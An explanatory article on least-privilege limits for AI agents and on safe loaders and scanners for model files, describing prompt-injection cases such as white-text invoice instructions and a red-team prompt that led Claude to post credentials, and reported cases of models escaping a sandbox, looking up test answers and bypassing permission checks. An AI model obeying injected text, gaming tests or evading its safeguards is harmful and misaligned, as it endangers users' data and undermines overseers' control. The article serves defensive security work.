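# Least-privilege execution and safe loaders for AI agents and model pipelines: what they protect against and where they fall short

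## What is least privilege, and why do AI agents and model files need it?

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program or user should have only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them. For example, a bank teller's login gives access to customer accounts but not to payroll, and a new phone app can't use the camera until the phone's owner allows it.

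In artificial intelligence, developers apply least privilege mainly to agents and loaders. Agents are language models that run in a loop with tools, so their output can delete a file or send an email. Loaders are programs that read a saved model from disk into memory. Both can let a stranger's data trigger actions on someone else's computer, with all the access that the computer's owner has.

### From text to action, and from file to memory

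A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program called a harness. The harness sends the model a block of text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model's reply may contain a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as "read file" with the path of an invoice. The harness runs that function on a real machine, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. The best agents now carry out long sequences of these steps on their own, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

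Every tool call passes through the harness, which can refuse it, so developers can enforce least privilege there. Once a shell command has started, it can do a great deal that the harness does not detect, so developers also confine the code itself in sandboxes. Agents need these limits because tool output enters the same stream of text as the user's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can get text in front of the agent can therefore try to give it orders, an attack called prompt injection. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) compare this to a flaw in conventional computers, which keep code and data in the same memory and are therefore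 open to whole families of attacks that get data to run as code.

Model files can cause the same problem when they are loaded. A trained model consists mostly of weights, often billions of numbers, with a short description of how to arrange them. Developers publish these files in public repositories such as Hugging Face, where almost anyone can open an account and upload. A user's script names the repository, and a software library downloads the files into a local folder. The loader then turns the bytes back into objects in memory, a step called deserialisation. In some formats, the file can specify operations as well as numbers. Files in pickle, Python's built-in saving format, can call functions as they load, and those functions run with the permissions of whoever started the script.

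### The rule of 1975 and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder gave least privilege its standard wording in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles. The sixth is that programs and users should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from accidents and errors. They also noted that if few programs hold a permission, few need to be audited when it is misused.

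Two more of the eight principles, complete mediation and fail-safe defaults, come up constantly in work on agents. Complete mediation requires the system to check authority on every access to every object. Without it, least privilege can't be enforced, since a program can bypass any limit that the system does not check. Fail-safe defaults means refusing access unless it is explicitly permitted, which favors a list of what is permitted (an allowlist) over a list of what is forbidden (a denylist). Saltzer and Schroeder argued that errors in an allowlist are easier to notice because they tend to block something legitimate and somebody soon complains, while an error in a denylist tends to let something through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

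The best-known account of what goes wrong without least privilege is *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). It tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write in that directory, so the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

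No component had malfunctioned. According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use for which file. A program tricked in this way into using its own legitimate permissions is called a confused deputy. An obvious fix was to make the compiler refuse to write to the billing file, but that would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed. Refusing to write anywhere in the directory would have blocked some users who had every right to write there. Tymshare let programs specify which of their two authorities they were using, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

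Hardy's own solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may use a particular object. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a ticket for the destination file. A user with no right to the billing file has no ticket for it, so the trick fails without any check on file names.

The compiler instead had ambient authority, which is permission that applies automatically to anything a program asks for, without the program having to specify which permission it is relying on. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defends capabilities against the usual alternative, access control lists, which record who may use each object. It concludes that confused-deputy problems are inherent in ambient authority, and that access control lists cannot delegate least privilege to a newly started program. Ambient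 authority is normal on an ordinary laptop, where any program the user starts, including an agent's harness or a Python script that loads a model, can usually open whatever the user can open.

An agent is a more easily confused deputy than the compiler was. The compiler received the file name as a separate input, but an agent receives everything as text, and anyone who wrote a document it opens can try to give it instructions.

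### What the agent holds and what the task needs

Suppose a user asks an assistant to total the invoices in one folder and email the sum to the accounts department. People seldom set up an assistant for a single job, so its permissions usually cover everything they might ask of it. For example, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code works on the user's own machine with access to files, shell and network because it would be of limited use otherwise. Approval prompts and a sandbox restrict that access. The following comparison shows what the invoice task needs and what a general office assistant with no such restrictions might be able to access.

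| | What the assistant holds | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read and write, whole disk | Read, invoice folder only |
| Mail | Read, send and delete, whole mailbox | Send one message to the accounts department |
| Shell | Any command the user could run | None, given a function that adds numbers |
| Network | Any address | The mail service only |
| Duration | Until someone revokes it | Until the message has gone |

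The middle column is the granted set, G, and the right-hand column is the needed set, N. H(S) is the set of harmful outcomes that someone could cause with the permissions in a set S. Because G contains N, H(G) contains H(N). Least privilege reduces G to N, which removes every outcome that requires at least one permission from G minus N. The outcomes in H(N) remain possible.

Suppose an attacker adds an invoice to the folder with a line of white text telling the assistant to find the user's saved passwords and post them to a website. An assistant that holds G can do this, but one that holds only N can neither read the passwords nor reach the website. Limiting the assistant to N also stops attacks that combine a permission the task needs with one it does not, such as mailing the user's medical records to the accounts department. But the white text could instead tell the assistant to report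 a total of 90,000 when the invoices add up to 9,000. Reading the invoices and sending that message to accounts both lie inside N, so tightening permissions cannot prevent this harm without also stopping the task.

A component's blast radius is the most damage it could do with its access if it failed or an attacker took it over, which is the worst outcome in H(G). The Frontier Model Forum says that an injection that achieves little against a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow tools could leak data or change systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the potential damage has grown as companies give their agents more access.

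The gap between the access a program needs and the access it has is wider when loading a model file. The loader only needs to read the file, set aside memory and copy numbers into it, yet an ordinary Python process can also reach a shell, the network and the user's other documents. The access a loader needs hardly varies from one model file to the next, so the designer of a file format can settle it once. An agent's needs, however, change with every request and sometimes halfway through one, as when an invoice refers to a credit note in another folder. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a central difficulty because agents revise their plans as new facts arrive, and access rules handwritten in advance soon stop fitting.

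### Why the limit has to sit outside the model

Anthropic groups the risks from agents by source. Users may misuse an agent, either maliciously or because they do not understand the command they requested. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested. Outside attackers may attack the agent through its tools, files or the network.

Model misbehaviour is the least familiar of these to conventional security, and it can occur without hostile aims. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 records rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission checks, and very rare cases in which it launched subordinate agents with the checks switched off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and each time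 the model was trying to complete the user's task. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but they are also better at finding workarounds that nobody thought to block.

A limit enforced by the operating system or the harness works the same way whatever causes the trouble, so its designer does not have to predict who will cause it or why. If the user's passwords never enter the environment where the agent runs, nothing can extract them from it, whether the cause is a careless user, a model that does more than it was asked, or an invoice containing malicious instructions. This assumes that the limit holds, and the software that enforces it can have bugs.

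The alternative is to train the model to refuse bad instructions and to add classifiers that catch what it misses. This has worked better than many expected. In tests by the security firm Gray Swan, very strong prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. By May 2026, Anthropic reported rates for Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% with one attempt and 5 to 6% after a hundred adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from each failure. The benchmark's grading reportedly changed in between, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but there is little doubt that the rates fell.

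Later models did better on some tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, from Anthropic's own figures, that injections against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a more general Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed far more often when attacks were hidden in material that an agent processes (3.77%) than when they were typed directly into the chat (about 0.05%), according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Not every release improves on the last. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, found Mythos 5 and its safeguards less effective at blocking injections, though Anthropic describes the later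 Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

Attack success rates this low are less reassuring than they would be for a spam filter, because one success can empty a mailbox and attackers can try many times with little effort. At a 0.1% success rate, someone who sends an invoice containing malicious instructions to a thousand different agents should expect about one to follow them. Even a test in which every attack fails doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If it were 2.3%, 129 attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty, and that calculation ignores attackers who adapt. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models and compromised every model at least once.

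These figures also cover only text from outsiders. In February 2026, in a controlled exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an external address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, whom the model has good reason to obey, so its defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outbound connection and keeping the credentials file out of reach. Classifiers that watch for overeager behaviour also miss some cases. The one in Claude Code's automatic mode catches about 83% of such actions before they happen.

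A model's training offers no protection against a hostile model file, because the file's code runs inside the loader before the model processes any input.

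## How can loading a model file run code, and how do safe loaders stop it?

A pickle file stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, which Python carries out in order when it loads the file. Those instructions can call functions, so a file that looks like a model can run an attacker's commands. Python's documentation warns that pickle "is not secure" and tells users never to load pickle data from an untrusted source. Machine learning developers routinely load such data. Pickle can save almost any Python object in a line or two of code, and PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks, uses it by default.

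### The pickle machine

The pickle machine, the simple interpreter that carries out these instructions, keeps a stack, or pile, of values. Most instructions put something on top or take something off. The table below follows a file that calls Python's harmless "print" function, which displays text on the screen. The table simplifies a demonstration in *Pickle Scanning*, Hugging Face's guide for users of its model repository.

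| Instruction in the file | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL builtins print | Imports the print function | print |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE "hello" | Adds a piece of text | print, "hello" |
| TUPLE1 | Turns the text into a list of arguments | print, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | Calls print with those arguments, so "hello" appears on the screen | None |
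| SHORT_BINUNICODE "weights" | Adds the data that the user expected | None, "weights" |
| STOP | Hands the top item to the program that opened the file | None |

The pickle machine discards "None", Python's placeholder for "no result", and the program receives its data and carries on as usual. If the first instruction had imported the "system" function from Python's os module, REDUCE would have passed the text to the shell as a command, and the user might not have noticed.

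A pickle stores functions only as names, which must refer to functions that the user's Python installation can already import. This hardly limits an attacker, because one of those functions is `exec`, which runs any text as Python code. The attacker can store a whole program in the file as text and call `exec` on it.

Legitimate files need function calls too. A Python class can specify a function that rebuilds its objects, and pickle writes that function's name and arguments into the file. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a saved PyTorch model is a ZIP archive that keeps the numbers in separate files, next to a small pickle that records how to put them together. That pickle calls PyTorch's own functions for rebuilding tensors, which are arrays of numbers, so a loader that refused every file containing a function call would refuse practically every PyTorch model.

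*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the instructions that matter for security into three groups, which import something, call it, or alter an existing object. The remaining instructions do routine work, such as adding a number to the stack. A defence must either distinguish legitimate uses of the risky instructions from malicious ones or do without those instructions.

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks that researchers have found in malicious pickles on Hugging Face. Some collect details of the computer or steal credentials, and others open a reverse shell, which gives the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. Almost all the malicious models on the site use pickle.

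### What a file format can hold

Pickle is dangerous because of how much it can express. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared the formats that five popular libraries recommend, recording whether each file holds a complete model or only its weights, and whether it describes the model as data or stores code objects directly. The table below draws mostly on their comparison. Every format in it can hold weights. In the table, "architecture" means which layers the model has and how they connect.

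| Format | Architecture | Custom objects | Can a file run its author's code by design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle, unrestricted | Yes | Almost any, if the user has installed the code for custom classes | Yes |
| Pickle with PyTorch's weights-only loader | No | Only types that the user approves | No |
| Keras format, safe mode on | Yes | Only types that the user registers | No |
| ONNX | Yes, as a graph of standard operations | No | No |
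| Safetensors | No | No | No |

Some kinds of model lose little in a restricted format. XGBoost builds its models from decision trees, which all have the same basic structure, so a plain JSON file can describe them. Neural networks vary far more. A developer who invents a new kind of layer has to get its code to the user, either inside the model file or alongside it. The Keras library lets developers wrap arbitrary Python code in a "Lambda" layer and save it with the model, and its safe mode is meant to refuse such layers. TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a graph of computations, and Digregorio and colleagues class it as open to arbitrary code execution by design.

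*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) concludes that the problem affects any format that mixes data with executable logic, not just pickle. A weights-only file contains no executable logic, but the user must then get the model's architecture elsewhere, usually from a library they have already installed. Sometimes the architecture comes from Python files in the same repository as the weights, and no weights format can restrict what those files do.

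### Scanners and their denylists

A model scanner inspects a file before anyone loads it. Hugging Face scans every pickle that users upload. Its scanner reads the file's instructions without executing them, lists the functions the file would import and highlights any that look suspicious. Many scanners rely on a denylist of dangerous functions such as exec and system. Scanners do not restrict the loader, so a malicious file can still run its code if a user ignores the warning and loads it.

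Python offers so many ways to run a command, read a file or open a connection that nobody can list them all. Hugging Face warns that its scanner is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. When Kellas and colleagues ran the scanner ModelScan on 84 malicious files, it missed nine. Five of those used functions that were not on its denylist.

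Scanners also raise false alarms, because it is hard to tell from a function's name why a file calls it. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the tool Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 benign models (25.1%). The 177 included all 21 files in their survey that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. Users who see this many false alarms are likely to start ignoring them.

The DITTO scanner imitates the pickle machine step by step without making the dangerous calls, then analyses what the file would do with each function it imports. In a test, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 benign ones. This is a large improvement, but its developers assembled the test set themselves, and no attacker had a chance to study DITTO and adapt.

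### PyTorch's fixed allowlist

PyTorch's weights-only loader runs the pickle on a restricted version of the pickle machine, which can use only a short allowlist of functions and types. PyTorch introduced the loader as an option in version 1.13, in November 2022, and made it the default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025).

The ordinary pickle machine responds to a GLOBAL instruction by importing whatever the file names. The restricted machine imports nothing and instead looks the name up in a fixed dictionary, stopping with an error if the name is missing. The dictionary in PyTorch's source code contains tensor types, the functions that rebuild tensors, and a few basic containers. Other instructions are also limited. For example, a file can append items only to an ordinary list. The "hello" file above would fail at its first instruction, before anything could call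 print.

PyTorch changed the default because the old one was "inherently unsafe", according to *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki's post announcing the change to users. A file from a colleague can be as dangerous as one from a stranger. The post cites an incident at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, where an intern attacked the training of large models, partly by inserting malicious code into checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save during training.

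The new default also broke loading for some harmless files. Plain sets of weights still load, but files that contain an entire model object do not, and arrays saved with the numerical library NumPy need the user's approval. According to the error message, the user can add the missing function to the allowlist or switch the restriction off, but should do either only if the source is trustworthy. PyTorch recommends switching it off for old files that hold a whole model object. An administrator can set an environment variable that forces the restriction on everywhere, regardless of the settings in individual scripts.

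PyTorch's developers say the loader does not stop a file from crashing the program or exhausting its memory. They try to prevent memory corruption but cannot rule it out.

Kellas and colleagues measured how often the allowlist is too short. They were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickles. In each, they compared the functions that the files import with the loader's default list. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one model used something that the loader would refuse. Users downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Together, the files used only 36 different forbidden functions and types, many from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers.

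Users often can't choose between safety and compatibility, because the choice is built into the library they use. Flair, a library for analysing text, turns off the weights-only loader inside its own loading function, since its models need functions that PyTorch does not allow. Kellas and colleagues describe a Flair model for finding names in English text that has over a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of the model's imports as suspicious. To establish that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to review the file's operations and then Flair's source code, which few users would do before loading a model.

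### PickleBall: a separate allowlist for each library

To avoid this choice, Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which generates a separate allowlist for each library. It analyses the library's source code, which defines what the library's models consist of, to work out which functions a legitimate model file would need.

Suppose a library defines a class called Model that contains weights of type Tensor, and a function called read_weights rebuilds Tensor objects. PickleBall starts by adding Model to a list of what a file may import. It then examines the parts of Model, finds Tensor, and adds read_weights both to that list and to a second list of what a file may call. It repeats this for every new type it finds. A file can then create a Model and call read_weights, but trying to import or call system causes an error.

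Keeping two lists matters because many types only need to be created, which is less dangerous than calling a function with arguments the attacker chooses. PickleBall also stops a file from renaming a forbidden function to match a permitted one.

The analysis can't be exact, because Python programs can attach new kinds of data to an object while they run. If a benign file imports something the analysis missed, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This let PickleBall load 12 Flair models that contained leftover training records no longer needed after training.

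The lists also grant far more than models need. For example, models saved with the Sentence Transformers library imported five functions and types and called two of them, while PickleBall's lists for that library permit 1,087 imports and 61 calls. But the lists leave out the functions that attackers normally use.

The main test of PickleBall used 84 malicious files and 252 benign models from 16 libraries. A benign model passed only if it loaded without error and gave the same output as it did without PickleBall. The researchers also ran two scanners and PyTorch's weights-only loader on the same files.

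| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Benign models flagged or refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist scanner | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Watches for a few system operations during loading | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| Weights-only loader | Fixed allowlist | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

(One passage in the paper has ModelScan raising no false alarms, but its results table and another passage count 16.)

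These results fit Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for allowlists. The scanners let attacks through, while the two loaders blocked them all but also rejected many harmless files. ModelTracer missed the most attacks because it does not treat reading or writing files as suspicious. It also has to load a file to monitor it, so the malicious code has already run by the time it raises an alarm.

PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 benign models (79.8%), against 157 (62.3%) for the weights-only loader. The whole gain came from four libraries with 95 models in total, of which PickleBall loaded 46 and the weights-only loader loaded none. In the other 12 libraries, the weights-only loader loaded every model and PickleBall loaded all but two. The overall percentages therefore depend heavily on the mix of libraries in the sample, and a user's results will depend mostly on which library they use.

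Most of PickleBall's failures involved YOLO models, which recognise objects in images. It loaded only 15 of the 51 models for the newest YOLO version in the test. Kellas and colleagues blame inconsistent naming, where a file uses a shortened name for a function but the allowlist contains the full name. If they are right, a modest change would fix the problem. Qin and colleagues see a harder problem, because some YOLO models use potentially dangerous functions such as getattr, which looks up any part of an object by name. Allowing getattr would make the allowlist much weaker, so it may be better to save such models in another way.

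PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to write the lists for a library, which it needs to do only when the library changes. Loading took 2.6% longer on average, but that comparison used the slower of Python's two pickle machines, and the slowdown against the faster one could be larger. Five of the 16 libraries also needed small manual changes to their source code before the analysis would work, so PickleBall is not yet fully automatic.

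As with the browser-agent test in the previous section, a perfect score doesn't rule out some misses. By a common rule, if there are no failures in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n, which here is 3/84, or 3.6%. This limit applies only to files like those in the sample. Scanners had already identified 82 of them on Hugging Face, and the researchers wrote the other two to evade scanners. Undiscovered malicious files may work differently.

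The test gives no limit for an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker would study the allowlist and look for permitted functions that do harm when called in an unusual order or with unusual arguments. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall, but they leave open whether one is possible, and the same question applies to the weights-only loader. The design is a better reason for confidence than the test, because an attacker would have to build the whole attack from the 60 or so functions that a file may call and the types that it may create, without access to a shell.

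### Safetensors: a format without instructions

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, removes the pickle machine altogether. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, which documents the format, a file has three parts:

- The first eight bytes give the length of the header.
- The header is a piece of JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions in the data.
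- The rest of the file is the numbers themselves.

The header may also include notes, but only as plain text. Nothing in the file can name a function, so the loader needs no allowlist. It reads the header and copies numbers into memory, which is close to the minimum described in the previous section.

The loader still has to check that the header matches the data. For example, a tensor with the shape 1 × 16 × 256, stored as 16-bit numbers, contains 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, so its start and end positions must be 8,192 bytes apart. Each tensor must begin where the previous one ends, and the final one must end where the file does. Because tensors cannot overlap, a small file cannot expand to fill the computer's memory. A 100 MB limit on the header stops an attacker from stalling the program with an enormous piece of JSON.

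Some of these checks exist because of an outside audit that Hugging Face, Stability AI and the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI commissioned from the security firm Trail of Bits. The audit report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), lists ten findings, none rated high severity. Three were rated medium, three low and three informational, and one was left unrated.

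The most notable problem was that the loader did not check the tensors' positions against the size of the file, so anyone could add extra data at the end. This allowed polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once. One program might read such a file as a harmless safetensors model while another read it as a different model with a hidden flaw. The auditors demonstrated this by making their PDF report a valid ZIP archive with four example polyglots inside. They also found that a tensor with very large dimensions could make the size calculation overflow, so that the result wraps round to a smaller number and may appear valid.

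Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings within about a month. It left the tenth, which concerned tensors of size zero, because PyTorch and other libraries produce them legitimately. The auditors also advised replacing JSON in the long run, since different programs can interpret the same unusual JSON differently. The format still uses JSON.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run arbitrary code. This is true of the format, but the auditors did find that danger in an accompanying script that converted PyTorch files to safetensors, because the script first had to load the pickle without restrictions. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step.

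The audit took two people one week, and Trail of Bits cautions that such a review can't find everything. It is still fairly strong evidence because there was so little code to review. Hugging Face says the library has about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format that Keras used. The library is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. When a file can't contain instructions for the loader to run, an attacker needs a bug in the loader itself, and a short loader has fewer places where one could occur.

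Safetensors is safer than pickle without being slower to load. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) compares the two formats on 11 models. Safetensors files loaded 1.24 to 1.87 times faster, which saved about six seconds on the largest, an 18 GiB language model. That is well short of the hundredfold gain on CPUs that EleutherAI advertised in 2023. Pickle was 1.26 to 1.51 times faster at writing files of about 1 GiB or more. This gives teams that often save large checkpoints during training a practical reason to keep using pickle, but the reason doesn't apply to people who download finished models.

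On 8 April 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository, while Hugging Face's two main maintainers continue to run the project day to day. The format did not change. The maintainers' work with the PyTorch team may matter more for security, because it could lead to PyTorch itself using safetensors to save models. PyTorch's save function still writes pickles by default, so every developer who uses it without considering the format adds to the number of pickle files.

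### How much pickle is left

Kellas and colleagues tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points over about two years. In March 2025, 44.9% of these 16,661 repositories contained pickle files. Monthly downloads of repositories with pickles had grown from 500 million to 2.1 billion over two years, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

The figure of 2.1 billion downloads overstates the danger, because about 1.7 billion of them were from repositories that also offered a safetensors version, which Hugging Face's Transformers library prefers when both are available. The repositories that offered only pickles are more worrying. They had over 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories.

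Pickles appear to be much less common in newer models. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, again with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickles in 929 of them (9.3%). The two figures suggest that most people who publish popular models have stopped using pickle. They do not show a fall from 44.9% to 9.3% across the site, because the later study left out every older repository. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM all published pickles in that period, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

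Older repositories have been slow to adopt safetensors. Hugging Face offers a tool that lets anyone convert a public PyTorch model to safetensors and send its owner a request to add the new file. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, collected more than 43,000 of these requests and found that owners ignored most of them. Many of the older repositories that did adopt safetensors did so through the tool. Some developers who tried the format reported errors when loading their models, or worse performance after conversion.

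Even when an owner accepts the new file, the old pickle often stays in the repository for compatibility. Other people may also add pickles when they adapt a model. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released their weights as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found modified versions of all three with an extra pickle file that contained only the training settings.

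## Where do safe loaders fail, and what do they not check?

A safe loader can fail to protect its users in three ways. It may have a bug that lets a file run code. Someone may have turned it off, usually because an older model would not load with it on. Or the file may load correctly, but the model in it may then cause harm. Developers can patch bugs and choose better defaults, but improving the loader will not fix a badly trained model.

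### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Keras's safe mode is designed to stop a model file from running its author's code. Digregorio and colleagues checked whether this worked in practice by studying the source code of Keras and of Skops, a Hugging Face library for saving models built with scikit-learn, a popular toolkit for conventional machine learning. Both libraries describe a whole model in JSON, a plain text format, and present this as safer than pickle. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, three in each library, and each one let a model file run any code its author chose.

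| Library | How the file got its code to run | Identifier | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | Named an ordinary Python function as a layer | CVE-2025-1550 | 3.9 |
| Keras | Used Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off | CVE-2025-8747, CVE-2025-9906 | 3.11.3 at the latest |
| Keras | Used an older format, for which Keras ignored safe mode | CVE-2025-9905 | 3.11.3 |
| Skops | Went from an approved object to a forbidden function | CVE-2025-54413 | 0.12.0 |
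| Skops | Gave a false module name for a function | CVE-2025-54412 | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | Made a documentation tool fall back to pickle | CVE-2025-54886 | 0.13.0 |

JSON text becomes dangerous when the loader turns names in it into working Python objects. In the first Keras flaw, the file listed `subprocess.run`, Python's function for starting another program, as a layer of the network. Keras confirmed that the name referred to a function, then called that function with arguments from the file. Keras's developers responded with an allowlist of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own.

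That allowlist soon failed because it permitted Keras's own functions, including one that turns safe mode off and another that loads a model. A file could call the first and then use the second to open a model without restrictions. This attack used only permitted functions, and the previous section left open whether the same is possible against PickleBall or PyTorch's weights-only loader. Keras's allowlist covered whole modules, though, which gave an attacker far more functions to use than PickleBall's 60 or so.

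The third Keras flaw took no skill to exploit. Keras still opens files in HDF5, its older format, but when a user requested safe mode for such a file, Keras accepted the setting and ignored it. Malicious code in a Lambda layer would still run. Google's security team declined to treat this as a vulnerability, telling the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode a security boundary and that "models are code". The Keras team disagreed and extended safe mode to HDF5 files.

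Two of the Skops flaws came from a mismatch between what the library checked and what it used. Skops has users review and approve any unfamiliar types in a file before loading it. For certain functions, it checked the module name and function name given in the file together, but when loading the file it ignored the module name and always took the function from Python's `operator` module, which includes a function that can call any other. A user could therefore approve a function that looked harmless and load a different one.

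None of these six attacks would work on a safetensors file, since it contains no names for the loader to look up.

### Two flaws in PyTorch's weights-only loader

PyTorch's weights-only loader blocked all 84 malicious files in the PickleBall test, but nobody had written those files to exploit bugs in the loader. Researchers have since published two such bugs.

In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands even with the weights-only setting on, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. OSV rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Ji'an Zhou, who discovered it, pointed out in the advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), that people had been choosing this setting because they knew the alternative was unsafe. Version 2.6.0 fixed the bug and made the weights-only loader the default, so everyone who had opted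 in before then had been relying on a vulnerable loader. The fix had been available for about 11 weeks when the advisory came out on 18 April 2025.

The second bug became public in January 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that a crafted file could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code in any PyTorch version before 2.10.0. PyTorch's developers had warned that they could not rule out memory corruption. Versions 2.6 to 2.9 use the weights-only loader by default but are still vulnerable to this bug.

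Other loaders in the same library can also have bugs. In March 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) described a deserialisation flaw in how PyTorch 2.10.0 loads pt2 files. An attacker needs local access to use it, but a working exploit was already public, and PyTorch's developers had not yet responded to the report.

This record is still much better than that of unrestricted pickle, where an attacker needs no bug at all. The two flaws published in a little over three years are both fixed, so users with an up-to-date PyTorch are reasonably well protected. But many users do not update. Digregorio and colleagues found that after Keras 3.9 was released, several versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most newer ones. They treat this as a hint of slow adoption rather than proof, because download counts include automated systems that fetch the same version repeatedly.

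### Can scanners catch what loaders miss?

A scanner might still catch a file that exploits a flaw in a loader. Digregorio and colleagues tested this by uploading their six attacks to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. They did not disguise the files. Hugging Face labelled three unsafe and two safe. The sixth never received a final label because one scanner did not finish.

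Both files with a "safe" label were in the Skops format, which none of the site's scanners supported. One scanner reported "no issue" for them instead of reporting that it could not read the format. PickleScan relied on the file's extension, so it flagged a malicious pickle with a `.pkl` extension but classed the same bytes as "not a pickle" with a `.skops` extension. Two scanners also raised false alarms on a Lambda layer that did nothing.

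*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports 22 routes by which five common libraries can load a pickle. Existing pickle scanners missed 19 of them entirely. The paper also lists 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and the best scanner missed 89% of those.

A scanner can also fail to return a verdict, and ordinary accuracy scores leave out these failures. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) ran three open-source scanners on files they had built. They grouped renamed copies of the same file, which left 70 malicious and 65 harmless groups.

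| Scanner | Reached a verdict (of 135) | Malicious groups caught (of 70) | Harmless groups flagged (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 135 | 70 | 60 |
| Fickling | 110 | 60 | 50 |
| ModelScan | 67 | 22 | 0 |

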